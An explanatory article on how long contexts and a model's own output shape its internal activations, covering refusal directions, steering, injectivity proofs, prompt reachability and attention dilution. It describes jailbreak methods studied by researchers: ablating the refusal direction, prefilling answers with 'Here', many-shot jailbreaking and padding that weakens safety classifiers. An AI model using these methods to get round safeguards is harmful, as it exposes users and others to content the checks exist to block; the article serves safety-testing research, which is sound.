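# How long contexts and self-generated text change the internal states a language model reaches

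## Tokens, activations and the generation loop

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next fragment. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers by repeating this step, one fragment at a time. To get the probabilities, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can often use to predict what the model is about to do, for instance whether it will refuse a request. The activations depend on the model's whole context, which is all the text it conditions on at that moment, including the user's question, the developer's instructions, documents, search results and whatever the model itself wrote earlier. In a long conversation, or a task on which the model works alone for hours, its own writing can make up most of the context. Researchers disagree about whether long and self-written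 contexts can bring the network into internal states that no short prompt can produce, or only make familiar states more common.

### One prompt through the network

A program called a tokenizer cuts a prompt into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of words, word parts and symbols. The network receives only each token's number in that vocabulary. OpenAI's developer guide to gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, uses the example prompt "What is 2 + 2?". In the gpt-oss vocabulary, "What" is number 4827, "is" with the space before it is 382, and the digit 2 is 17 both times it occurs.

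Each number selects a vector, the token's embedding. Its length is a design choice: the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer as two additions, leaving out some details of normalisation and position:

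$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the activation at position $i$ when layer $l$ begins. The attention term brings in material from earlier positions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the contribution of one attention head as

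$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix and the weights $a_{i,j}$ are positive and sum to one. The head computes the weights by comparing the vector at position $i$ with the vector at each position up to and including $i$. At the question mark, some head might put most of its weight on the two digits and the plus sign. The second term, the MLP or feed-forward network, transforms the vector at one position without reference to any other, so that, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) puts it, the residual stream is the only channel between layers and positions.

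Because $j \le i$, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Only the last position has access to the entire prompt, so the model makes its prediction there. After the final layer, one more matrix turns the last position's vector into a score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

### The loop

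The network outputs a probability distribution over the next token, and a separate routine picks either the most probable token ("greedy" decoding) or a random one weighted by the probabilities. The routine appends that token to the context and the network runs again. This repeats until the routine picks a stop token.

In OpenAI's example, the model first generates a short remark to itself that the user is asking a simple arithmetic question, and then generates the answer "2 + 2 = 4." The digit 2 is token 17 in both the question and the answer. When the network computes the distribution from which "4" is chosen, the remark is already part of the context, and attention operates on its positions in the same way as on those of the user's question. Self-generated tokens are tokens that the model produced and that have become part of its context.

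Recomputing every position for every new token would mostly repeat earlier work, so servers keep a cache. For each position and layer, it stores the keys and values, which are two transformed copies of the residual stream that attention at later positions needs. The tokens determine everything in the cache, so it holds no private memory beyond the visible text. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) rebuilt the cached values from the residual stream, and they matched bit for bit in every model tested that used ordinary full attention.

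### Who writes which tokens

A language model processes a chat as one long sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends and which role it belongs to. The gpt-oss format has five roles (system, developer, user, assistant and tool). It also divides the assistant's messages into answers for the user, tool calls, and chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. OpenAI advises developers not to show this reasoning to users.

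| Part of the context | Usual writer | Can an ordinary user write it? |
|---|---|---|
| System and developer messages | The model's provider; the developer of the application | No |
| User messages | The end user, or the application when it inserts data | Yes |
| Assistant answers | The model | Only by getting the model to produce them |
| Hidden reasoning | The model | No |
| Tool output | A program, such as a search engine | Indirectly, for instance through a web page |

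"Ordinary user" means someone typing into a chat window. The application attaches the role labels, according to the first edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour (OpenAI, 2024). If a user types out an invented conversation, all of it therefore goes into a single user message. Developers have more freedom. The sample code in the gpt-oss guide composes a conversation by hand, including assistant reasoning that no model wrote, and anyone running a downloaded model can set every token. Outsiders can also add text to a model's context, for example by hiding malicious instructions in a website, which OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists among the ways a model can go wrong.

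The context also does not keep everything the model wrote. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to drop the reasoning before the next turn once the model has given a final answer. If the user then asks "What about 9 / 2?", the context contains the first question and "2 + 2 = 4." but no longer the remark about simple arithmetic. Reasoning that ended in a tool call stays in, because the model has to continue from it. OpenAI also tells developers to replace the token that ended the answer with a different end marker.

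### Directions, probes and steering

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions in that space, meaning vectors whose strength in an activation tracks a concept. The projection of an activation $x$ onto a direction $\hat{r}$ of length one is the number $\hat{r}^\top x$, which measures how far $x$ extends in that direction. For example, if $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$ and $x = (3, 4)$, the projection is 3.

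The refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues is the example to keep in mind. They took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, ran a chat model on each, and recorded activations at the template tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. For every layer and every one of these positions they subtracted the mean harmless activation from the mean harmful one. This gave a set of candidate vectors, and they kept the one that worked best on a further set of instructions. Then they intervened in two ways:

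$$x' = x + r \qquad\text{and}\qquad x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x$$

Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous. Removing the component along $\hat{r}$ (in the small example above, turning $(3, 4)$ into $(0, 4)$) made the models comply with harmful requests they otherwise refused. The pattern held in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters.

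A permanent edit to the weights, mathematically equivalent to the removal, raised the success rate on HarmBench, a set of 159 harmful requests, from 7.0% to 79.2% for Qwen 7B. For Llama-2 70B, the success rate after the edit was only 4.4% with the model's default system prompt and 62.9% without it. Arditi and colleagues doubt that the prompt's wording explains the whole gap, but a few sentences of context still made the weight edit much less effective.

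Steering adds a vector to a model's activations during the computation. It requires access to the model's internals and can produce activations that no text produces. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that it almost always does. A probe reads activations without changing them. It is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on activations to predict a label such as "true statement" or "harmful request". High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but showing that later layers use it requires an intervention such as steering.

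Later work has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from a direction for refusing, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while it complies. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 types of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, although steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The original method is still in use, for example in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which applies it to the newer Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

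In long contexts, the refusal direction is best used as a measuring tool. Projecting each token's activation onto it and averaging over each turn of a conversation gives a curve that shows drift. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) does this with a different direction. But Arditi and colleagues calibrated the refusal direction on single instructions, at the positions directly after them. A reading taken 50,000 tokens into a conversation is far outside those conditions, so a low value there is weaker evidence that the model will comply than the same value after one sentence.

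### The same tokens give the same activations

The equations above contain no term for who wrote a token. At the first layer, the activation at position $i$ depends on the token there and its place in the sequence. At each later layer, it depends on the previous layer's activations at positions 1 to $i$. With fixed weights, every activation at position $i$ is therefore a function only of tokens 1 to $i$. Mishra and colleagues write the same function for a token in the prompt and a token the model generated one step earlier.

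*Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (Zhang, 2026) tested a practical version of this. Qwen3-4B continued from a saved and reloaded cache of a document and produced the same 24 tokens as it did after processing the document afresh. The logits for the next token differed by at most 0.02. The test is tiny, and the derivation is stronger evidence, but the 0.02 difference needs explaining.

Because of rounding, a model can give different outputs for the same prompt even with greedy decoding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$, and the order of additions changes with the hardware and with how many requests a server handles together. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis that identifies the number of requests handled together, which varies with server load, as the main reason one prompt can get different answers from the same service. In an example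 from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead and the texts diverged from there. In the same paper, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a mathematics competition varied across 12 hardware set-ups with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in a common 16-bit format. The variation disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic.

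Rounding does leave one small difference between text the model generated and the same text pasted in. A server processes pasted text in a single pass and generated text token by token, so it does the additions in a different order. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared cached generation with full recomputation in three models and report that the outputs diverged in all 31,500 pairs of runs. That is hard to reconcile with their own controlled comparison, where only about 1% of tokens changed. Their clearest result is that no token changed in 32-bit arithmetic, so the difference comes from the number format and not from what the model computes.

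Text that looks the same can consist of different tokens. When the gpt-oss model restates the user's question in quotation marks, for example, the question mark and the closing quotation mark merge into one token, number 16842. To reproduce the model's state, a copy of a context has to match the original token for token, including role markers. Given such a copy as input, the model reaches the same state as it did after writing the text itself, so any state it can reach through its own output can also be reached through input.

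### What remains open

The argument does not address the effect of length. A context of 100,000 tokens is a different input from one of 20, whoever wrote it. Its activations may lie in a region (a range of activations with a shared effect on behaviour) that no short input reaches, or in one that a well-chosen sentence would also reach. Deciding between these possibilities requires measuring the activations produced by both the long context and such a sentence.

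Then there is the matter of whether the model gets there by itself. For a starting prompt of $n$ tokens, the probability that the loop produces a particular continuation of $m$ tokens is

$$P(t_{n+1}, \dots, t_{n+m} \mid t_1, \dots, t_n) = \prod_{k=1}^{m} P(t_{n+k} \mid t_1, \dots, t_{n+k-1})$$

Any single long text is very improbable. Even if every token had a probability of 0.9, a given continuation of 1,000 tokens would occur about once in $10^{46}$ attempts. The relevant quantity is the total probability of all the continuations that end in the region, which can be close to one or close to zero. Self-generation affects this total because the model's own distribution sets the probability of each continuation.

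The last question is whether a user could have written the tokens. Anyone can send tokens that fit into a user message. If the tokens include hidden reasoning or earlier assistant answers, an ordinary user has to get the model to produce them, though a developer might insert them directly.

This matters for safety testing because much of it uses short prompts. Arditi and colleagues measured refusal on HarmBench and on the 100 harmful instructions of JailbreakBench, each a single request, and cut the answers off at 512 tokens. Such a test samples the activations that directly follow a brief request. If long contexts bring the model to new regions of activation space, the test will miss those regions however many short requests it includes. If long contexts only make the model more likely to reach regions that short prompts also reach, short prompts can still find the failure but will misjudge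 how often it happens in use. When users can write the tokens, testers also have to account for people deliberately searching for the worst input, as in many-shot jailbreaking, where an attacker fills the context with invented examples of compliance. To tell the first two cases apart, a study needs a short-prompt control that tests whether a brief input brings the model to the same region or the same behaviour.

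## What the mathematics says about reachable states

### Counting the inputs

A language model has a finite vocabulary and a finite context limit, so it has a finite number of possible inputs. Each input gives exactly one activation at a chosen layer and position, and the natural position to choose is the last one, where the model makes its prediction. If $V$ is the vocabulary and $r(s)$ is the activation at the last position of the token sequence $s$, the set of states reachable with at most $n$ tokens is

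$$R_n = \{\, r(s) : s \in V^{\le n} \,\}$$

where $V^{\le n}$ stands for all sequences of one to $n$ tokens. Any sequence that fits within a limit of $n$ tokens also fits within a limit of $n+1$, so $R_n \subseteq R_{n+1}$. A higher limit can add states and never removes one. Self-generated tokens need no separate treatment here, because the same tokens give the same activations whoever wrote them.

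Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and any of them can appear at any position. There are therefore $128{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{102}$ sequences of 20 tokens and about $10^{510{,}721}$ sequences of 100,000 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish. These counts are upper bounds on the number of reachable states, since two sequences might produce the same activation.

### Different prompts, different activations

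There are reasons to expect many such coincidences. Attention averages over positions and normalisation throws away the length of a vector, so a long text could easily lose detail on the way to the last position. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that, in exact arithmetic, it almost never loses enough for two prompts to coincide. If a developer draws the initial weights at random from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and trains for any finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, then with probability one

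$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s) \neq r(s')$$

for all prompts within the context limit. A function with this property is injective.

The proof fixes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights $\theta$:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

Sums, products, exponentials and the smooth activation functions in most current models are all real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes them around every point, so $h$ is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, much as a curve drawn on paper has no area. Finding one choice of weights with $h(\theta) > 0$ is therefore enough to show that $h$ is zero only on a set of volume zero. Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a choice by hand. If the two prompts first differ at some early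 position, they set up an attention head that puts nearly all of the last position's attention on that position.

The exceptional set of weights for each pair of prompts has volume zero, so random initial weights fall outside it with probability one. This remains true after training, because a gradient step almost everywhere only stretches and bends the space of weights and so cannot map a region with volume onto a set with none. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, their exceptional sets combined also have volume zero.

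Taken literally, the theorem implies that long contexts reach states that short prompts cannot, because every sequence of 100,000 tokens gives an activation that no shorter sequence gives. The same is true of every sequence of 21 tokens compared with those of 20. Even adding a full stop to a prompt takes the model to a state it could not have reached otherwise, so exact novelty is too common to be of much use in safety testing.

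### Sixteen bits per number

The theorem treats activations as vectors of real numbers with unlimited precision. Computers commonly store each number in 16 bits, so a vector of 4,096 numbers takes 65,536 bits and has at most

$$2^{65{,}536} \approx 10^{19{,}728}$$

different values. There are more sequences of 3,863 tokens than that, about $10^{19{,}729}$. At that length at least two sequences must give exactly the same vector, so injectivity at the last position cannot hold for a real model with a long context. Among sequences of 100,000 tokens, there are on average about $10^{490{,}993}$ for every possible value.

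The sets $R_n$ therefore cannot keep growing forever. However, the count does not identify which sequences share a vector, and it gives no reason to think that a long context shares its vector with a short prompt. Prompts of 20 tokens can account for at most about $10^{102}$ of the $10^{19{,}728}$ values. The count also covers only a single vector, whereas a model's next steps depend on the keys and values in its cache for every earlier position. Two contexts with the same final vector give the same distribution for the next token, but their distributions for the token after that can differ because attention reads the earlier positions again.

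Nikolaou and colleagues searched for collisions, in which two different prompts produce the same activation, and found none. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code and compared about 5 billion pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two last-position activations was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. In a harder test, they chose the 10 prompts with the closest activations, appended every token of the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs. These are good tests of ordinary text, but they cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and the collisions that the 16-bit count guarantees may all involve gibberish. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits produced no collisions either, but this result has limited bearing on the count, which is about rounding activations.

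Injectivity also allows SipIt, an algorithm from the same paper, to recover a text from the activations at every position of one layer. It works from left to right. The activation at position 1 depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries vocabulary entries until one reproduces it. It then fixes that token and does the same at position 2, continuing to the end of the text. For $T$ tokens this takes at most $T \times |V|$ trials, and using gradients to choose which token to try next makes it much faster. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 3,890 seconds when trying tokens in random order.

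Nikolaou and colleagues also measured the distance between the last-position activations of different prompts in GPT-2 Small, and reported it by prompt length. The distance rises over the first tokens and then levels off, and the gap between the smallest and largest distances stays bounded, so long prompts evidently do not keep spreading apart. Nikolaou and colleagues do not report how far long prompts lie from short ones.

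### Vectors that no text produces

If an experimenter can choose the input vectors freely instead of choosing tokens, a transformer can reach almost anything. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove this for layers of the common form

$$g(x) = f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + x$$

where LN is the normalisation step and $f$ is attention or an MLP. Normalisation keeps the input to $f$ within a fixed bound, so the output of $f$ has some maximum length $M$. To reach a target $y$, one needs an $x$ with $x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. The right-hand side is a continuous function that maps a large enough ball into itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a function leaves at least one point of the ball where it is. That point is the required input. Every output of the layer therefore has an input that produces it (the function is surjective), and stacking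 layers preserves the property.

Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors for which GPT-2's last layer decodes into a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published years after the model was trained. They could use vectors outside the embedding table, whereas a prompt can supply only one of the table's vectors at each position. They state that their theorems do not directly apply to attacks through prompts.

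Mishra and colleagues show how much this restriction matters for steering with a vector $v$. In a model with random weights and a random steering vector, the probability is zero that a steered activation on one prompt equals the ordinary activation on any other prompt, at any position (Theorem 4.2). The probability is still zero when the vector is the kind that researchers use, a difference between the mean activations on two contrasting sets of prompts (Theorem 4.4). Even if the vector is chosen so that the steered activation equals another prompt's ordinary activation at one position, the two almost surely differ again at the next (Theorem 4.5). A prompt could therefore imitate a steered model through a whole answer only if an event of probability zero occurred at every token.

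All three proofs reuse the argument for injectivity. The squared distance between a steered activation and an ordinary one is again a real-analytic function of the weights, so one example in which it is positive is enough. For a random vector, setting $v = 0$ reduces the function to the $h$ above, which already has such an example. A difference-of-means vector itself depends on the weights, so Mishra and colleagues have to construct an example. In the simplest case, where the two prompts differ in length, they set every weight to zero except the vectors that encode position. The two activations could then match only if all prompts in one contrast set had the same length and all prompts in the other set shared a different length. Mishra and colleagues exclude this case by assumption.

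They also assume that no position has the same token in every prompt of a contrast set, and they say that all practical sets meet this condition. Strictly speaking, chat prompts do not meet it, because they all begin with the same markers. Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from template tokens that all their prompts share. The gap looks repairable, at least in the part of the proof that depends on final tokens. That part must rule out the case where one set always ends in one token and the other set always ends in another, and a shared template rules this out too.

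Mishra and colleagues tested this empirically by giving SipIt steered activations from three chat models of about 1 billion parameters or less (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B). For 10 harmful prompts, they removed the refusal direction from the activations, and for 10 other prompts, they added a vector for an "evil" persona. SipIt recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but on steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When they forced the algorithm to accept the nearest token at each position, the result was usually the original prompt, and the model answered it as it normally would without steering.

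SipIt only searches prompts of the same length as the original, so Mishra and colleagues also tried contexts with many worked examples and several methods of prompt optimisation. None reproduced the steered activations. In one attempt, they showed Llama-3.2-1B a steered answer and told it to copy the text. The model copied it word for word, but its activations at those positions still did not match the steered ones.

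### Near misses

These theorems rule out exact matches, but safety depends on whether a prompt can bring the model into the same region as a steered or long-context state. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close steered activations are to ordinary ones. Their theory also does not cover rounding, though a test with a model rounded to 4 bits gave similar results. They measured distances only to the nearest state their searches found, so a prompt they never tried could produce a closer one.

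Short prompts cannot come close to every point in activation space, even if coming close only means matching the sign, plus or minus, of each of the 4,096 numbers in a target vector. There are $2^{4{,}096} \approx 10^{1{,}233}$ combinations of signs, more than there are prompts of 241 tokens or fewer. Long contexts could in principle reach parts of the space that short ones miss, if the model uses that much of it.

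The number of short prompts is not a limit if a behaviour depends mainly on one or a few directions. Reaching each of 1,000 levels of the projection onto the refusal direction takes only 1,000 suitable prompts, and there are $10^{102}$ possible 20-token prompts. The count therefore allows for a 20-token prompt that pushes the projection as low as 50,000 tokens of conversation do, but it doesn't show that such a prompt exists.

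An attack in the same paper shows that matching an internal state exactly may matter little for behaviour. Mishra and colleagues forced several models to begin their answers to 572 harmful requests with the word "Here". In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the success rate from 3.8% to 92.8%, compared with 99.0% for steering. (They counted an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases, which is a crude measure.) One token, which a developer can insert but an ordinary chat user cannot, had almost the same effect as steering, which produces internal states that no text can reproduce. In a version of the model trained against perturbed activations, however, "Here" succeeded on none of the requests, while steering succeeded on 91.0%.

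### Computing by writing

A model that generates text uses its own tokens to carry out a computation, and theorists have found a difference between computing in one pass and in many. In a single pass, information goes through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Each generated token adds another pass, which can build on the tokens produced by earlier passes.

Suppose a model is given a list of $n$ rearrangements of five cups in a row and must work out their final order. A person reading the list from left to right only needs to remember the current order, which is one of 120 possible orders. If the model writes down the current order after each rearrangement, every step is equally easy, because it only has to apply one rearrangement to one order. If the model has to answer immediately, it must combine all $n$ rearrangements within its fixed number of layers. Computer scientists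 believe this is impossible once $n$ is large enough, but they have not proved it.

The belief rests on circuit complexity. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if their gates can take majority votes and their size grows at most polynomially with the input. Essentially all known results for transformers without chain of thought place them inside this class, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). The cup problem is one that most theorists think lies outside it. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out what intermediate tokens add in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023):

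| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length $n$ | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Nothing outside L, the problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory |
| About $n$ | All regular languages, which include the cup problem; nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages |
| A polynomial in $n$ | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

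A regular language is a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check in one pass through the input. Context-sensitive languages are a much larger class, and checking them may take memory proportional to the input's length. Proofs that transformers can recognize such languages typically construct a transformer that imitates a simple machine step by step, using the generated tokens as memory.

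*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) assumes that the number of bits per activation grows with the logarithm of the total length. It also assumes that attention is "saturated", meaning that a head divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions, and that the model can normalise several parts of the residual stream separately. The first assumption is closer to practice than it sounds, since the base-2 logarithm of 100,000 is about 17, but it allows the number of bits to be any constant multiple of the logarithm, and real number formats do not grow with the input. Li and colleagues instead assumed finite precision. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), they showed that chain of thought lets a constant-depth model solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally many layers.

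In the five-cups example, the activation at the end of the prompt determines, by injectivity, the whole list of rearrangements and therefore the final order. But the model has not yet computed that order, and its remaining layers cannot extract it if the list is long enough. After the model has written out its working, its state can contain the final order in a form it can use.

It is less clear how much these results imply for an actual model. The limits are asymptotic, meaning that no fixed model handles lists of every length. They don't rule out a model that handles lists of 20 rearrangements, because a large enough network could store the answers. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal caution that training may not find them.

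The state may also be new only relative to that one prompt. Another short prompt could give the final order outright and perhaps bring the model to much the same region. Whoever wrote that prompt would first have to work out the order, which is easy for five cups but would be very hard for a problem that took a model hours.

### What ten tokens can do

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) directly tested how much short prompts control a model's outputs, but they did not measure its activations. In *What's the Magic Word?*, they borrowed the idea of a reachable set from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and chose a target token for each. Then they searched for a prompt of at most 10 tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the target the model's most probable next token. They tested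 Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b.

When the target was the token that actually came next in the article, the search succeeded over 97% of the time. For targets among the 75 tokens that the model already considered most likely, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. For targets drawn evenly from the whole range between the most and the least likely token, the rate for Falcon-7b fell to 46.43%. A target's initial likelihood had surprisingly little to do with the number of prompt tokens needed to reach it. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

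These rates are lower bounds, because the search can fail even when a working prompt exists. With the vocabulary of 65,536 tokens that Bhargava and colleagues give for Falcon, there are about $10^{48}$ possible 10-token prompts, and the search tries very few of them. But a single next token is an easy target. Many different activations lead to the same most probable token, so a prompt can produce the target token without bringing the model close to a particular internal state.

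The same paper has a theorem about how length affects control, for one attention layer in isolation. Suppose a passage of $m$ tokens is already in place and someone adds $k$ control tokens. Without them, the layer's output at some position has a component of length $\lVert y_\perp \rVert$ at right angles to the desired output, and the control tokens have to cancel it. They cannot do so if

$$\lVert y_\perp \rVert > k \cdot \frac{e^{\alpha}\, \sigma M}{g}$$

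Here $\sigma$ measures how much the layer can amplify a vector, $M$ is the maximum length of a control vector, and $\alpha$ is the upper limit on a control token's attention score. The denominator $g$ is the sum of the exponentiated attention scores of the $m$ tokens already in place. The right-hand side grows in proportion to the prompt length $k$, so longer prompts can overcome more.

It also shrinks as $g$ grows, which matters more for long contexts. If the existing tokens all have similar scores, $g$ is roughly proportional to $m$, so ten control tokens can cancel only about 1/5,000 as much in a passage of 100,000 tokens as in one of 20. The bound leaves out the residual stream, the MLPs and all other layers, and $e^{\alpha}$ can be large enough to make the bound useless in practice. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that the 97% would hold for long contexts, and Bhargava and colleagues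 list longer prompts and longer passages as future work.

Later work suggests that prompts give less control than earlier results implied. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters for a story with a given level of formality, which a separate classifier scored from 0 to 1. After each attempt, the model received automatic feedback that its story was too formal or too informal, along with a reminder of the target. They counted a level as controllable if the model could get within 0.1 of it from at least 90% of the conversation openings.

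With no examples in the first request, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns, although the range widened from turn to turn. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Examples in a single message helped Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B more than five turns of feedback did. The feedback often made the models overshoot the target instead of settling on it. Larger models did better, but even the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random answers.

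The two studies' results are easier to reconcile once we account for the inputs they tested. Bhargava and colleagues searched for any string that produced the target output, however meaningless, while Cheng and colleagues used requests built from a template, much like those a user might write. Cheng and colleagues also checked by hand that some input could produce the levels they asked for, so when an ordinary request failed, the output was still reachable with a different input.

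Their method has a blind spot, too. It estimates the reachable set by sampling, and it ignores outcomes whose probability is below a chosen threshold $p$. For $N$ categories of outcome and a permitted error probability $\delta$, the required number of samples is

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

With 10 categories, a 5% error probability and a 1% threshold, that comes to 528 samples. An outcome that occurs once in a million samples would almost certainly be missing from the estimate, even though some prompt produces it.

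## What length alone does: safety classifiers on padded inputs

Padding a context with harmless filler is the simplest way to make it long. The filler contains no examples to imitate and nothing the model wrote itself, so padding comes closest to showing the effect of length alone. The most detailed evidence comes from safety classifiers, models that label a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. Companies run them alongside chat models to block harmful requests and outputs.

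### Attention dilution

To compute its weights, an attention head exponentiates a score for each position and divides by the sum. Suppose only one token matters. Its score exceeds the others by $g$, and the other $n-1$ tokens all have the same score. Its weight is then

$$a = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + n - 1}$$

With $g = 7$, $e^g$ is about 1,097, so the token counts for as much as 1,097 filler tokens. Its weight is 0.52 in a context of 1,000 tokens and 0.011 in one of 100,000, an effect called attention dilution. To keep half the weight, the token needs a gap of $\ln(n-1)$, which is 6.9 at 1,000 tokens and 11.5 at 100,000. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the same logarithmic growth for any fixed number of important tokens.

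If $k$ tokens matter and make up a share $s = k/n$ of the context, their combined weight is

$$\frac{k e^g}{k e^g + n - k} = \frac{s e^g}{s e^g + 1 - s}$$

and $n$ drops out. A passage that makes up 1% of the context gets 92% of the weight whether the context has 10,000 tokens or 100,000. In this model, then, length only does harm by shrinking the share of the text that matters.

The gap between scores cannot keep growing to compensate for a longer context. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that every attention weight in a standard transformer eventually shrinks towards zero as the context grows. A finite vocabulary gives a bounded set of embeddings, and each layer maps bounded vectors to bounded vectors, so the difference $\delta$ between a head's highest and lowest score has a fixed maximum. In a context of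 $n$ tokens, no token can therefore get a weight above $e^{\delta}/n$.

The theorem doesn't give the context length at which this happens. When Veličković and colleagues ran two Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens, $\delta$ averaged 5.69 across the heads of the smaller model and 5.82 across those of the larger. With a spread of 5.82, a single token can get at most 0.3% of the weight in a context of 100,000 tokens. But the highest value in the smaller model was 14.78, which would allow a weight of up to 96% at that length. A few heads could therefore still put most of their weight on one token at lengths where the average head cannot.

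### What the simple model leaves out

Real scores depend on content, and some filler competes much more strongly than other filler. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." in a long context and asked Qwen2.5-1.5B for the code. The model answered at least 96% of the questions correctly at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens when the filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21% when the same positions held statements in the same format, some of which gave a different code for the river.

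Across five small models, the attention left on the correct statement explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss, compared with 2% to 8% for the logarithm of the length. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, errors barely increased until attention on the statement fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. Liu did not intervene on attention, so these are correlations, and they come from a single artificial task.

Attention heads also put much of their weight on the first few tokens, regardless of what those tokens are. In *FocuSFT* (2026), after ordinary fine-tuning, a model put only 13.5% of its attention on the content of a 4,096-token sample. Some newer designs restrict attention to the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, and *DashAttention* (2026) notes that this limits how many tokens a head can attend to.

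A smaller attention weight does not necessarily change what the layer does. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that normalisation can undo dilution. If the filler adds nothing to a head's output, the relevant signal shrinks without changing direction, and normalisation restores its size.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured a case where this rescue fails. They trained a model of 0.6 billion parameters to name the document that answers a query, and then increased the number of documents in its context from 500 to 10,000, or about a million tokens. At one late layer, they split the attention output into the part from the correct document and the part from all the others:

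| Documents in context | Size of the attention output | Size of the correct document's part, relative to the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 47.48 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 45.36 | 0.74 |
| 2,500 | 43.03 | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 36.90 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 30.27 | 0.01 |

The output shrank by only about a third, but material from other documents had replaced almost everything from the correct one. Normalisation cannot recover a signal that has been replaced in this way. The model found the right document for 95.8% of queries at the smallest size and 0.2% at the largest.

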